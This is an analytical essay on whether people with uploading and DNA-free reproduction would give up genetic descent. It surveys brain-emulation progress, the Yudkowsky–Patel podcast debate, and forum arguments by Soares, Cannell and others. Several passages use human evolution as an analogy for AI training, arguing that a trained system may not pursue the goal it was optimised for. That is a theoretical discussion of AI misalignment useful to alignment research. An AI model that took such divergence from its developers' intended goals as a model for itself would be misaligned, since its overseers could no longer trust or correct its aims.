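# Would technologically empowered humans give up genetic reproduction?

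## The question and the technologies it turns on

Genetic reproduction means creating new people who inherit DNA from their parents. Every human so far has been created this way, and until recently people had no reason to consider alternatives. Donor eggs and sperm already let people raise children who inherit none of their DNA. Uploading, which means copying the working structure of a brain into a computer that then runs the mind, would let a person continue to exist without a body or genes. Some writers expect that most people with such technologies would leave no genetic descendants. Others think far more people would keep having children genetically than this view assumes.

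Suppose a doctor tells a woman that her child can be healthier, cleverer and longer-lived than any child born so far, but only if it carries none of her genes. She would still name the child, raise it and love it. (In the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's version, the DNA-replacement offer, all of the child's DNA is rewritten into another material.) She has every reason to accept if she wants a flourishing child, and to refuse if she wants copies of her genes. Most parents have never had to find out which they want, because having a child has nearly always meant passing on their genes.

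### What evolution selected for and what people want

Biologists measure evolutionary success by inclusive genetic fitness, which is how well an organism spreads copies of its genes, through its own offspring and through its effect on relatives' offspring. Relatives count because they carry some of the same gene variants. Under Hamilton's rule, named after the biologist W. D. Hamilton, a gene for helping a relative spreads when *rb* > *c*, where *c* is the number of offspring the helper gives up, *b* is the number of extra offspring the relative gains, and *r* is how closely the two are related. For full sisters, *r* is one half. A gene that leads a woman to forgo one child so her sister can raise three more will therefore spread, since half of three is more than one.

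Relatedness in this sense means shared genetic variation within a breeding population, not total overlap in DNA. Chimpanzees share 95% of a human's genes, as Yudkowsky points out in his 2007 essay *Thou Art Godshatter*, but no human's fitness rises when a chimpanzee breeds.

The same essay explains why people do not try to maximise any of this. No animal brain could foresee that a child who eats fat in autumn will live through the winter and have children years later, but natural selection could produce brains to which fat tastes good. Fat, sex, status and the company of one's children became rewarding because pursuing them tended to spread genes in the conditions in which humans evolved. Such desires are proxy motives. When our ancestors became able to reason about distant consequences, they used that ability to get more of what they already liked, and in time they invented contraception.

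Wanting children is also a proxy motive, and it differs from wanting copies of one's genes. A man who cared above all about copying his genes would be eager to donate to a sperm bank, because he could have many offspring without paying to raise them, yet few men volunteer. Meanwhile, couples spend years and much of their savings to adopt an unrelated child. Many adopters tried for a child of their own first, so adoption doesn't show that people are indifferent to genetic ties, but it does show that the wish to raise a child can persist without them.

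Sperm banks and contraceptives are unlike the situations in which natural selection shaped human motives. Uploading would differ from those situations much more.

AI researchers took an interest in the question because training an AI system resembles natural selection in one respect. Developers repeatedly adjust the system towards whatever behaviour scores well, but this does not guarantee that the system will care about what the score was meant to measure. Kaj Sotala, in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023), sets out the usual argument in three steps. Evolution optimised humans for inclusive genetic fitness; humans did not end up pursuing it, as contraception shows; so we should not expect an AI trained towards some goal to pursue that goal either. Sotala thinks the first step is technically incorrect and the second misleading, and how much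 the human case implies for AI is also disputed. But the human case is the only one available in which a selection process produced minds able to redesign their own circumstances, so it may show whether a selected goal survives when those who carry it gain new powers.

Human history so far does not settle whether people would give up genetic reproduction. *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* contrasts two views. The AI researcher Nate Soares stresses that humans never adopted genetic fitness as a goal, even once they could understand it. Jacob Cannell answers that humans have made enormous numbers of copies of themselves, and that evolution therefore did well. Soares's side doesn't dispute that there are more than eight billion people. Some on that side object that selection rewards a gene's share of the gene pool and not the size of the population, but their main reply is that it is too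 early to judge, because no one has yet had the technology to do without DNA. The remaining disagreement is therefore about the future.

### The options, by how much genetic descent each leaves

| Option | DNA passed on | Is there a child to raise? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conception | Half of each parent's | Yes |
| Edited embryo | Half of each parent's, apart from the edits | Yes |
| Donor egg or sperm | Half of one parent's, none of the other's | Yes |
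| Child on a non-DNA substrate | None | Yes |
| Upload who has no children | None | No |
| Upload who copies itself | None | No, though there are new minds |
| Newly designed digital child | None | Yes |

Parents who edited an embryo would pass on far more of their DNA than parents who use a donor egg, though editing sounds more radical and is still experimental. An editor might alter a few places in a genome of about three billion letters. A woman who uses a donor egg passes on none of her DNA, though her partner still passes on half of his if his sperm made the embryo.

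The figure is zero in each of the last four rows, so someone who counted only genetic fitness would treat those rows alike, but parents surely wouldn't. A child on another substrate might carry its parents' sequences as stored information, and with them a family resemblance. An upload's copies would share its memories and character. A newly designed digital child, meaning a digital mind (one that runs on computer hardware) built from scratch, might inherit nothing except its upbringing. Whether any of this counts as descent is a separate question.

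The table shows only what each choice adds. Someone who raises two genetic children and uploads at eighty has already reproduced, and someone who uploads young and childless may have nieces and nephews, who count toward inclusive fitness. Genetic lines would end on a large scale only if whole families made the same choice early.

It also matters whether people give up children or have children without passing on their genes, and arguments on this subject often confuse the two. A childless upload is much like someone today who decides against a family because they want other things more than to be a parent. The woman in the doctor's office who accepts the offer fully satisfies her wish to be a parent and gives up only the DNA. Falling birth rates are therefore evidence mainly about people's readiness to do without children, while donor conception and adoption are evidence mainly about whether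 people would accept the doctor's offer.

Radical life extension belongs in neither group, because it postpones the choice. A woman with frozen eggs and centuries of healthy life ahead of her could be childless at ninety and still have a genetic child at three hundred. If she puts it off forever, the genetic result is the same as if she had refused, but an observer could never be sure that she wouldn't have a child later. A population in which hardly anyone dies can also keep growing with very few births.

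### How far brain emulation has come

Donor conception is routine, but the two kinds of upload require a working copy of a particular person's brain (a whole brain emulation), which nobody has made.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation matches a brain's outputs but may produce them by a different internal process, while an emulation matches them by running the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. The report gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model will most likely make up a plausible one, whereas an emulation would recall the memory or report that there was none. A person who uploads to go on living presumably wants an emulation.

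To build an upload, researchers must record the activity of a living brain, map its wiring, and fit a computer model to both. Mapping destroys the brain. After death, technicians fix the tissue chemically, cut it into slices often tens of nanometres thick, and image them, usually with electron microscopes. Software then traces each neuron through the stack, and people correct its mistakes. With today's methods, an upload could have more genetic children only from eggs, sperm or embryos already in storage.

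The largest brain map by number of neurons covers the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly, with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. Google Research produced it with the Janelia Research Campus and other partners, and announced it in September 2026 in *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026). A human brain has 86 billion neurons, roughly half a million times as many, and Januszewski and Jain describe modelling it as still out of reach.

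Researchers have mapped only fragments of mammalian brains. Zanichelli and colleagues report maps of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, which holds about 120,000 neurons, and of about the same volume of human temporal cortex, which is 0.00007% of the human brain. In the human sample, people had fully checked 104 of some 16,000 cells. A complete human map would take up at least two zettabytes, enough to fill two billion one-terabyte drives.

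Costs have still fallen a long way. *Building Brains on a Computer*, a 2026 essay by Maximilian Schons, who led that project, puts the first worm map, published in 1986, at about $16,500 per neuron and recent maps of small animals at about $100. Mapping a human brain for a billion dollars would require bringing that down to one cent per neuron. Human checking has been the slowest step, and an AI tool that Google released in 2025 cuts it by a factor of about 80.

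Recording looks like the harder problem, since it has to happen in a living brain. Nobody has recorded 90% of an animal's neurons at once at single-cell resolution. The best recording of the worm *C. elegans* captured around half of its roughly 300 neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues expect physical limits to prevent near-complete recording in mammals for the foreseeable future. Anyone emulating a human would therefore have to infer how the neurons behave largely from dead tissue, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably.

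In March 2026 the chief executive of Eon Systems, a San Francisco startup, announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. A video showed a virtual fly walking, grooming itself and feeding, alongside a display of its simulated brain activity. The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), describes a much more modest achievement. The team connected an existing model of about 140,000 simplified neurons to an existing virtual body. Every 15 milliseconds the program reads the activity of a few chosen neurons and turns it into commands such as "walk" or "groom", which ready-made controllers in the body carry out. The model largely leaves out learning and hormonal changes.

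*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a critique from the same month, argues that a short script (if dust, groom; if sugar, feed; otherwise walk) could have replaced the brain model and produced much the same video. An experiment at the University of Washington supports this objection. Bing Wen Brunton's team trained a network built on a worm's wiring to drive a virtual fly's body, according to The Transmitter's *Digital sphinx raises questions about connectome models*. Fly-like movement on a screen is therefore poor evidence that anybody has copied a fly.

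After the male fly's wiring diagram came out in September, hobbyists soon used it to play video games, and the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault stressed that nobody had uploaded a fly. Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that a wiring diagram gives the number of connections between two neurons but omits how strong each connection is, how long a signal takes to cross it, and the electrical properties of the cells.

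Much larger simulations exist, but their wiring is based on much less biological data. In November 2025 a Japanese and American team ran a model of an entire mouse cortex on the Fugaku supercomputer, with almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, according to the Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations*. The neurons are detailed, but the team drew on databases of mouse cell types and connections, so the model represents a generic mouse cortex rather than that of any one mouse. At human scale, researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons in 2024, using 14,000 graphics processors. According to Schons, the program ran at 1/120 of natural speed and covered about five minutes of brain time, and its wiring was guessed from an MRI scan far too coarse to show a single cell. A German group at Jülich plans a run of similar scale on the JUPITER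 supercomputer, according to Futurism's *Computer Brain*. The obstacle is evidently not computing power, and *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) names experimental data as the main barrier. It holds that emulations of animals with under a million neurons could arrive within the decade.

For a human, the estimates lie far apart:

| Source | Human emulation | Stated uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
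| Schons | Late 2040s, on optimistic assumptions | 20 to 50 years |
| Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* | "Likely a few decades away" | Not given |
| Survey of 312 neuroscientists | 2125 (median) | 10% chance by 2075, 90% by 2200 |

Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie ran the survey in autumn 2024 and reported it in *What are memories made of?* (2025). The median dates were 2045 for a worm and 2065 for a mouse. Only 12% of the memory specialists and 7% of the other neuroscientists they approached replied, so the medians may not represent the field. Respondents were also unsure whether this could be done at all from a preserved brain. Their median probability was 40% using only the brain's structure and general knowledge of the species, and 62% if recordings from that individual's brain cells were also available.

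The gap between 2049 and 2125 exists partly because the forecasts were of different things. The survey defined an emulation as a digital brain whose behaviour is indistinguishable from that of the biological brain it is based on, which is close to what uploading a person would require. Schons was estimating something easier, a human brain assembled from many people's data, without any particular person's memories or personality. He regards transferring a whole identity as a further, more speculative step. The later dates are therefore more relevant to a person hoping to survive by uploading. A couple who wanted a digital child might not have to wait as long, since the child's mind need not be a copy of anyone's.

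## The case that people would take a better offer without DNA

Nobody can yet offer parents a child without DNA, so those who think most people would accept such a child argue from what parents already want. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are the best-known defenders of this view. They think people's desires have led them to reproduce genetically only because there has been no other way to satisfy those desires, and that people will switch once a better way exists. Yudkowsky defended the view in 2023 on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, where Patel disputed most of it.

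### Yudkowsky and Patel

Patel noted that most people today still want children, have them and look after their relatives. He granted that people bent on spreading their genes would use condoms less and sperm banks more. But there are billions of humans, with more to come, so he thought they hadn't strayed far from what natural selection favoured. Yudkowsky replied that how far people stray depends on their options. He argued that intelligence creates options that are off-distribution, meaning unlike the situations in which natural selection shaped human motives. The further people move from those situations, he argued, the less their choices will have to do with genetic fitness.

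He then described the DNA-replacement offer, in which someone credible tells a couple that their child could be a bit smarter, much healthier and even a little more cheerful if they agree to replace its DNA with another storage material. The new material ages more slowly. DNA accumulates damage over a lifetime, and the chemical tags that help keep a cell in its specialised role can flip, so ageing cells start to lose that role. The child would have neither problem and would still be similar to its parents. Yudkowsky thinks many people who want children would say yes, because the offer gives them so much more of what they want from a child.

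Patel first thought that the genes might still be passed on, since copying them into another material is still copying them. Yudkowsky ruled this out by specifying that the procedure completely rewrites the information instead of saving it. He had a good reason to insist, because if the parents' sequences survived in a new medium, people could still argue about whether that counted as passing on genes. A complete rewrite removes that dispute, but it is in tension with the promise that the child will be similar to its parents, since much of that similarity comes from the parents' sequences. The designer would have to record the parents' traits, produce them by other means, and discard the sequences. Parents who still refused would have to want the sequences themselves or distrust the designer.

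Patel said most people would refuse the offer. Yudkowsky agreed that they might, because it would sound weird, but he thought smarter people would be more likely to accept if they believed it. Patel replied that most people are not that smart, and that genes spread equally well whether or not the parents are clever. Yudkowsky thought it was awkward to argue from intelligence, since it is rude to tell someone who refuses that a few more IQ points would change their mind. He asked Patel to suppose instead that people's friends were all doing it, and that nobody doubted it worked or found it strange. He then asked whether parents would really choose a sicker, duller and less pretty child out of sentimental attachment to one molecule.

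Patel thought people would keep reproducing genetically, though he added that nobody knows. He preferred to go by the available evidence that people still have children even though they already live in a world very unlike their ancestors'. Yudkowsky answered that this is to be expected, because nobody has yet offered people everything they want from children without the DNA.

Yudkowsky also pointed out that Patel could fill a gallon jar with his own DNA using PCR, a standard laboratory method for copying it. Patel hadn't, and Yudkowsky took this as a sign that he didn't care about copying his DNA. The example is weak because DNA in a jar leaves no offspring and so adds nothing to anyone's inclusive genetic fitness. Even a man who longed for a hundred grandchildren would have no use for it.

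Then Patel said that he would take the offer. He was "down with transhumanism", the view that people should use technology to overcome the limits of their biology, and his children would get the new cells. Yudkowsky pointed out that both of them would accept, so Patel was attributing to hypothetical other people a choice he wouldn't make himself. Yudkowsky called that a bit condescending and said he had more faith in normal people. Patel replied that he was calling their choice different, not wrong. He said the people who would refuse weren't "weirdos like me and you" and were probably more numerous.

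Patel and Yudkowsky later argued about how to predict a choice that nobody has faced. Patel wanted to start from the world as it is. Yudkowsky objected that the same reasoning would predict that the year would never be 2024, because it never had been before. Patel answered that there are strong reasons to expect the year to change, and that human preferences are less predictable than dates. Yudkowsky agreed that they are somewhat less predictable, but asked whether Patel expected people to stop wanting children, food and status when the new year came. Patel didn't, but he thought preferences might not carry over to a situation unlike any so far. For example, if people could have four eyes and judge distances better, he wouldn't assume that they'd want to. Yudkowsky replied that people have no established preference for four eyes, whereas parents do have one for healthy children and go to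 some lengths to satisfy it.

Both men were extrapolating, so Patel's complaint that a forecast isn't evidence also applies to his own forecast. He assumed that people will keep doing what they do now, which is to have genetic children, while Yudkowsky assumed that they will keep wanting what they want now and asked what those wants would lead to under new conditions. Yudkowsky's method is usually better when conditions change a great deal, but it works only if he has listed the wants correctly. If a genetic tie is one of the things parents want, they would lose something by accepting the offer as well as gain something.

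### Soares's questions and a test with engineered genes

Soares had asked similar questions the year before in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), posted under the screen name So8res. He granted that most readers probably care about having children and care about them very much, but he asked whether they fundamentally care that their children have genomes. He also asked whether a parent whose children were going to move to silicon would protest that almost all the value at stake had been destroyed. He thinks parents would go on loving their children.

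Soares also asks whether you would agree to be killed now if something else then used your atoms to spread your particular genes as effectively as those atoms could. Someone who cared only about genetic fitness would consider this close to the best offer imaginable, but Soares expects his readers to find it abhorrent. He says he would eagerly accept if his replacement instead pursued his "coherent extrapolated volition" (roughly, what he would want if he knew more and had thought for longer), partly because he'd expect it to bring him back before long.

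The same post has a gentler version. Someone offers to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a module that does the same job by calculation, such as getting you to settle in safe places with plenty of food. The module predicts further ahead than your instincts do. Because potential partners might find you dull afterward, the operation also makes you more attractive by exactly enough to compensate. A person who wanted only to spread their genes would accept the operation, but Soares would refuse it.

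These questions show that people don't care about their genes above everything else, but that isn't enough to support Yudkowsky's prediction. A violinist would refuse to die so that a machine could fill the world with violin music, but she would still care about violin music. The silicon question has a different weakness, which is that Soares asks whether the move would destroy almost all the value. A mother could mind losing the genes a lot and still answer no. She is also thinking of children she already loves, and that love would probably survive a change of material, as it would survive an illness. The DNA-replacement offer is a better test of how a couple would choose to have a child, because the couple doesn't yet have that child to love.

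Another test comes from an online debate over whether humans count as one of evolution's successes. One participant argued that people clearly care about propagating their bloodlines, since adoption is usually a last resort. A commenter on the other side agreed that most people prefer children of their own, and shared the preference, but wondered whether they want to pass on their genes or to feel that the children are really theirs. The commenter imagined genetic engineering that makes children cleverer, stronger and taller and prevents most genetic diseases, but has to modify a very large number of genes. The commenter would use it, and suspected that most parents would too, as long as the child still felt like something they had created. On this account, parents want a child who looks a bit like them and has "their mother's eyes", however those eyes are produced.

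This seems a fairer test than Soares's, because it starts from the preference that adoptive parents often had first and is meant to explain it. But it involves much less change than the DNA-replacement offer. Even after thousands of edits, a child would still inherit nearly all its DNA from its parents. Some parents might accept the engineering for that reason and refuse a complete rewrite.

### The argument, premise by premise

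Yudkowsky and Soares don't set the argument out formally, but it seems to need four premises:

1. What people value about having children is the children, who are there to be loved, do well and feel like theirs. People don't value the copying of their genes.
2. Technology will make it possible to have such children without passing on any genes.
3. Those children will be better off by their parents' own standards.
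4. People choose what is better by their own standards, once they believe that it works and it no longer seems strange.

The conclusion is that nearly everyone who has the technology will stop passing on genes.

| Thought experiment | What it supports | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| DNA-replacement offer | Premise 1, among people who would accept | Premises 2 and 3 |
| The same offer when all one's friends accept | Premise 4 | Premises 2 and 3, and that many people have already accepted |
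| Children moving to silicon | Premise 1, for children who already exist | Premise 2 |
| Death in exchange for a gene-spreading replacement | Only that genes are not people's overriding goal | That such a replacement is possible |
| Engineering that changes many genes | Premise 1, if the child still feels like the parents' own | That the engineering works as promised |

None of the thought experiments supports premise 2 or 3. Premise 2 is a question for engineers. Premise 3 would stay uncertain long after the technology arrived, because nobody could be sure that the new material keeps people healthy at eighty until somebody who had it turned eighty. Yudkowsky explicitly asks us to suppose that the offer is credible. The first parents offered it couldn't assume that, and they would be choosing for a child who could not reverse the decision.

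Premise 1 has the most support, some of it from what people already do, such as using contraception. In the comments under Soares's post, Quintin Pope argues that selection never produced a direct desire for genetic fitness because ancestral humans had no concept of it for such a desire to attach to. James Payor partly disagrees. He thinks our ancestors had some sense of how many descendants they had and how powerful their family was, and he finds some of these concerns among his own values.

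In the same thread, Ben Pace describes what a woman could do with current medicine if she wanted to maximise her genetic descendants. She could have most of her hundreds of thousands of eggs removed, then pay other women to carry them or persuade infertile couples to use them. Pace guesses that many women could have 50 to 100 children this way, and a few could have tens of thousands. Hardly anybody seems to want this. Shoshannah Tekofsky replies that a woman who tried it would face public condemnation and perhaps legal trouble, and that others might shun her children. That would explain why women don't do it, but not why so few seem to wish they could.

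Rob Bensinger adds a test in which condemnation matters less. Suppose parents could expect more descendants by raising many poor children with few prospects than by raising one or two comfortable ones. People who wanted only to spread their genes would be strongly tempted to have the larger family, and it would be odd for them to feel revulsion at the idea.

The low number of men who volunteer at sperm banks is weaker evidence than it looks. Martin Randall, another commenter, found that the banks accept only 1–10% of applicants and that customers pass over many of the men accepted. Donors must also donate regularly and abstain from orgasm in between, which makes it harder to find a partner. So most men could not easily have dozens of children this way.

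Some commenters say that premise 1 is false of them. Tekofsky knows people, most of them women, who make every major decision with the number and quality of their offspring in mind. She also identifies strongly with a "strain" that runs through several generations of her family, which she compares to a bloodline. But she doesn't count her mediocre eyesight as part of it. She wants to continue a selection of traits, and might well accept an offer from a designer who kept them.

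A commenter called "the gears to ascension" wants children to have every pattern of behaviour that the genome now encodes, except the harmful ones. They expect to convert their own genes into equivalent behaviour on a computer one day, and would count it as a failure if any adaptation were lost in the process. They would presumably let their children move to silicon but refuse a complete rewrite. So people who answer Soares's question as he hopes may still turn down Yudkowsky's offer.

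So premise 1 is true if it means that very few people want to maximise copies of their genes. But the conclusion needs something close to the claim that nobody cares about genetic descent, which is less certain.

### From "some would" to "nearly all would"

Yudkowsky's direct evidence in the interview was that he and Patel would both accept. Both describe themselves as transhumanists, so they are a poor guide to what a typical couple would do. Soares is a poor guide too. The official online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Yudkowsky about the dangers of advanced AI, includes a page headed *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*. There the two say they are the type of people who could think of machines that feel and dream as humanity's children, and whose love for friends and neighbours doesn't feel so different from love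 for the strange minds that humans might one day build. People who already feel this way about digital minds would have little reluctance to give up DNA.

Neither that page nor *Human Values Are Contingent*, another page of the supplement, repeats the DNA-replacement offer. *Human Values Are Contingent* does note that individual humans differ a lot in their values. Yudkowsky and Soares mean this as a warning to AI developers, since a process that produces such varied minds is a bad way to instil one particular goal. But it also counts against the conclusion that people would take the offer, because if human values vary that much, some people probably value genetic descent for its own sake.

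Yudkowsky and Soares think that some disagreements would disappear if people knew more. Once it was clear enough that leaded petrol was damaging children's brains, legislators who disagreed about regulation in general could agree that they didn't want that. Yudkowsky could say the same about his offer, since nearly all parents want healthy children. But he and Soares don't expect complete agreement even with perfect knowledge. Two couples could accept the same facts about a child's health and still differ over how much the family line matters.

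Earlier in the online debate, the commenter with the gene-engineering test asked readers to suppose that humans collectively decide to upload and then reproduce digitally. An opponent read this as a prediction that everyone will upload, and called it ridiculous because it put enormous probability on one very specific future. The commenter replied that the opponent had added the certainty of "will". The commenter claimed only that people may make choices that don't spread their genes, by uploading or in some other way, because spreading genes isn't their aim. This claim is much easier to defend than the prediction the opponent attacked, but it is also much weaker than the conclusion that nearly everybody will stop having genetic children.

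The difference between most and nearly all is large in absolute numbers. If 95% of eight billion people accepted, 400 million would still be having children with DNA. Yudkowsky's side has a good reply, which is that the offer would be repeated in every generation. The children of a couple who refuse would face the same choice, but a couple who accept would end their genetic line for good, because nobody has saved the sequence. If nine in ten people accepted in every generation and all families were the same size, one person in a thousand would still carry human DNA after three generations, or eight million out of eight billion. After six generations, eight thousand people would.

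But this calculation assumes that the children of people who refused are no more likely to refuse than anyone else. That is hard to believe, since parents who refused on principle would presumably teach their children that principle.

### Whether greater intelligence would make people accept

Yudkowsky claims that smarter people end up with more options that their ancestors never had. This is hard to dispute, and it supports premise 2. He also claims that smarter people are more likely to take this particular offer, because they adjust more quickly to unfamiliar ideas and so would sooner stop finding it weird. He gave Patel no data for this.

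Even if he is right about weirdness, that would remove only one kind of refusal. A woman who says no because the idea is strange may well change her mind once she understands it, but one who says no because she wants her grandmother's line to continue already understands the offer. More intelligence would help her get what she wants, perhaps by finding a treatment that makes the child nearly as healthy and keeps most of its DNA.

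Yudkowsky ought to accept this, because he has long argued that a very intelligent mind could have almost any goal. His prediction is compatible with that view only if most people who refuse do so because the offer is unfamiliar. That may be true, but he gives no evidence for it. More intelligent parents might also think of more reasons for caution, such as defects that appear late in life or dependence on the only company that can repair the new material.

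The claim is also very hard to test. When someone refuses, Yudkowsky can say that they would accept if they were smarter, so no refusal by anyone alive today could count against the claim. He raised the point himself, but only as a matter of politeness. A study could check whether more intelligent people are keener on the offer now, and the result would be some evidence, but his claim also covers minds more capable than any human so far.

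His version with the friends is more convincing, since people often accept practices they once found strange when those around them adopt them. But it assumes the friends have already accepted, so it could explain how a practice spreads from half the population to most of it, but not how it reaches half. Enthusiasts like Patel might spread it that far if their children turned out visibly healthier than everyone else's. Social pressure can also discourage acceptance. If all of a couple's friends have refused, accepting is the strange choice, however intelligent the couple may be.

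Which norm prevails may depend on historical accident. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, Yudkowsky and Soares say the Christian belief that God made all human beings played a real part in ending most slavery. They would like to think humanity could have ended it without that belief, but they doubt that history supports this. Attitudes to DNA could depend just as much on which ideas happen to spread first.

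People's values can also change to fit what they say about themselves. Alex Flint, another commenter on Soares's post, observes that many young adults wrongly believe that money is what they ultimately value, and that by the end of their lives they act much more as if it were. Similarly, if an offer to replace their child's DNA led some parents to say that the DNA matters to them, they might come to care about it more than they did before the offer.

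## The case that enough people would go on having genetic children

In a 2023 post, *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Jacob Cannell judges success over the whole species, which can flourish while many of its members leave no descendants. His argument therefore does not require most parents to refuse the DNA-replacement offer. On this view, human genes have a future as long as a fair number of people keep having genetic children, however many others upload.

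### Counting the species

Cannell measures success roughly by the number of copies of the genes that make humans human. He counts the population of a typical great ape species as a mild success and puts the human score more than 10,000 times higher.

He isn't troubled by the habits that Yudkowsky and Soares cite, such as using contraception and ignoring sperm banks. In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, his dialogue with a writer who posts as TekhneMakre, he points out that in many species only a tiny fraction of individuals reproduce at all. Selection depends on such differences, because it couldn't make any gene more common if everyone left the same number of offspring. He also thinks it doesn't matter why somebody has no children, since a girl who dies of measles and a woman who decides against a family both leave no children to carry their genes.

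Cannell also thinks that some people have always aimed to have descendants. An ancient Sumerian who lived for the success of his children and kin was pursuing genetic fitness, even without a term for it. Some men today go to great lengths to donate sperm for little or no pay, and a few have committed felonies to do it. TekhneMakre accepts the most prolific donors as examples, along with Genghis Khan and women who choose to have a dozen children, but thinks there are very few such people. The two disagree about Elon Musk. Cannell thinks Musk is on course for very high genetic fitness without consciously seeking it, while TekhneMakre asks how many sperm donations Musk could make if he actually tried.

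TekhneMakre also uses a thought experiment to argue that headcount doesn't measure what selection favours. Gene A gives its carriers slightly more offspring than other members of the species, but every copy of it slightly lowers everyone's fertility. Gene B does the reverse. If the habitat can support only a fixed number of animals, A will spread through the whole species, even if it drives the species extinct, and B will disappear. Cannell replies that species and local groups also compete, so those in which genes like A spread tend to die out. TekhneMakre answers that selection within species has shaped organisms far more than selection between species.

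TekhneMakre seems to be right about the biology, so the existence of eight billion people is weak evidence that humans want what selection favoured. But a headcount is still a sensible way to judge whether humans with DNA will be around in large numbers.

By the end of the dialogue, TekhneMakre had stopped calling humans "misaligned" with evolution, because natural selection has no goal for the long-run future. TekhneMakre proposed "selection-misaligned" instead, for cases where a process selects for one thing and produces a mind that pursues another. This concession doesn't help Cannell much, because if natural selection has no goal, the size of the human population can't count as achieving it.

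### Why some people would probably remain

The participant in the online debate who called universal uploading ridiculous gave reasons that fit Cannell's case. Uploading might never become affordable for everyone, and even if it did, people differ too much for all of them to choose it over having children. Industrialisation has not reached some peoples who live without contact with the outside world, and uploading presumably wouldn't reach them either.

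Large numbers strengthen the argument. Cannell says a population will almost always do better on genetic fitness than its typical member, because individual oddities average out. Suppose each of eight billion people has only a one in 100,000 chance of continuing to have genetic children when alternatives are available. About 80,000 people would still do so, and the chance that nobody would is practically zero.

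This calculation assumes that people decide independently, but they often don't. A war, a legal ban or a cheap and widely admired alternative would affect nearly everybody at once. Even uncontacted peoples survive partly because their neighbours leave them alone. Cannell accepts a version of this point. He gives a 50–90% chance that if a single medieval person took over the world by powerful magic, the resulting world would still do reasonably well by genetic fitness. He expects power to stay spread among many agents, so his confidence depends on that forecast as well as on human variety.

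The same debate participant argued that new forms of life seldom wipe out old ones, noting that humans haven't exterminated ants, let alone bacteria. The participant added that digital minds would have little use for Earth-like planets and could settle in places too cold for biological life. Commenters on Cannell's post debated a possible counterexample, in which early photosynthesis released oxygen that destroyed much of the life then on Earth. One called this a brief dip before a great increase in diversity, and another replied that most of the lineages alive at the time died out. The second comment is more relevant here because the question is whether one particular lineage continues.

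Ants are also a poor comparison because they never had the option of becoming human. Human DNA would disappear if its carriers chose to become digital minds, even if digital minds left biological humans in peace.

The extinction of the Neanderthals, the nearest precedent, shows a different danger. They disappeared about 40,000 years ago, around the time modern humans were taking over their territory, and researchers still dispute the cause. *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity* models Neanderthal populations without competition from modern humans, and suggests that their small numbers might be enough to explain their extinction. (Allee effects are the difficulties, such as finding a mate, that animals face when there are few of them.) A few hundred holdouts could die out in the same way, even if no one harmed them or changed their minds. Tens of thousands would be much safer, provided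 they lived close enough together to meet and marry.

### What 0.001% would amount to

In another forum discussion, a participant imagined humanity spreading across the galaxy, mostly as emulations and AIs, with 0.001% of sentient beings keeping some human DNA as a pet or out of nostalgia. The participant argued that this would still leave far more copies of our DNA than the Neanderthals were ever going to have. Most species have never been numerous enough to exceed this human total.

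The argument depends on the total number of minds. If 0.001% of eight billion minds had human DNA, there would be 80,000 humans, 99.999% fewer than today. The galaxy would need 800 trillion minds for that share to match today's population. With a billion billion minds, ten trillion would have human DNA, far more people than have ever lived. A commenter on Soares's 2022 post, published under the name So8res, similarly said that colonising the galaxy would make humans much better at increasing their genetic fitness than any other animal, but thought it probably wouldn't happen.

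A digital mind that stores a vial of human DNA is keeping some DNA but not having genetic children, and the same would have been true of Patel if he had filled Yudkowsky's gallon jar. A people's DNA can also become more common after the people themselves die out. Neanderthals are extinct, but many Europeans and Asians carry between 1% and 4% Neanderthal DNA, and their populations have grown so large that the world now has more Neanderthal DNA than ever before. That DNA survived because some Neanderthals had children with modern humans, which an upload without stored eggs or sperm couldn't do.

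Someone in the same discussion asked why seven billion humans should count as a success for natural selection but not a million, or a hundred. Natural selection has no such threshold, so anyone who calls a given number a success has to choose one. Cannell counts anything short of extinction or near-extinction as a kind of success, and says that even a few million humans, in biological bodies or detailed simulations, would be a partial success.

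One commenter, applying a much higher standard, guessed that if people got AI to do what they wanted, the future would contain about 1% of what was possible from a purely genetic point of view, and called that a failure. Cannell answered that nobody says the world's richest people have failed at being wealthy because they have $100 billion when the most anyone could have is perhaps $100 trillion.

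The same future can support opposite conclusions under the two standards. If eight million people were still having genetic children after everyone else had switched, Cannell could call it a partial success, and Yudkowsky could say that 99.9% of people had done what he predicted. Cannell's position is easier to defend because his standard is easier to meet, but that also means he could be right even if nearly everybody gave up genetic reproduction.

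### The missing ruins

Cannell also argues from archaeology that intelligence does not commonly lead species to stop reproducing. If it did, he says, we should expect to find traces of some that stopped, such as clever dinosaurs that suddenly died out, the ruins of elephant cities or a sunken Atlantis built by whales, but nobody has found any.

The strength of this argument depends on how many intelligent species there have been and how easily we could find their remains. Suppose *n* earlier species developed technology, each had a probability *p* of dying out because its members stopped reproducing, and we had a probability *d* of finding the remains of any that did. The chance that we would find nothing is then (1 − *pd*)*ⁿ*. If *n* is three, *p* is 90% and *d* is 100%, that chance is one in a thousand, so the lack of ruins would be strong evidence that *p* is lower. If *d* is only 1%,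 the chance is 97%, and the lack of ruins is almost no evidence about *p*. If *n* is zero, we would find nothing regardless of *p*.

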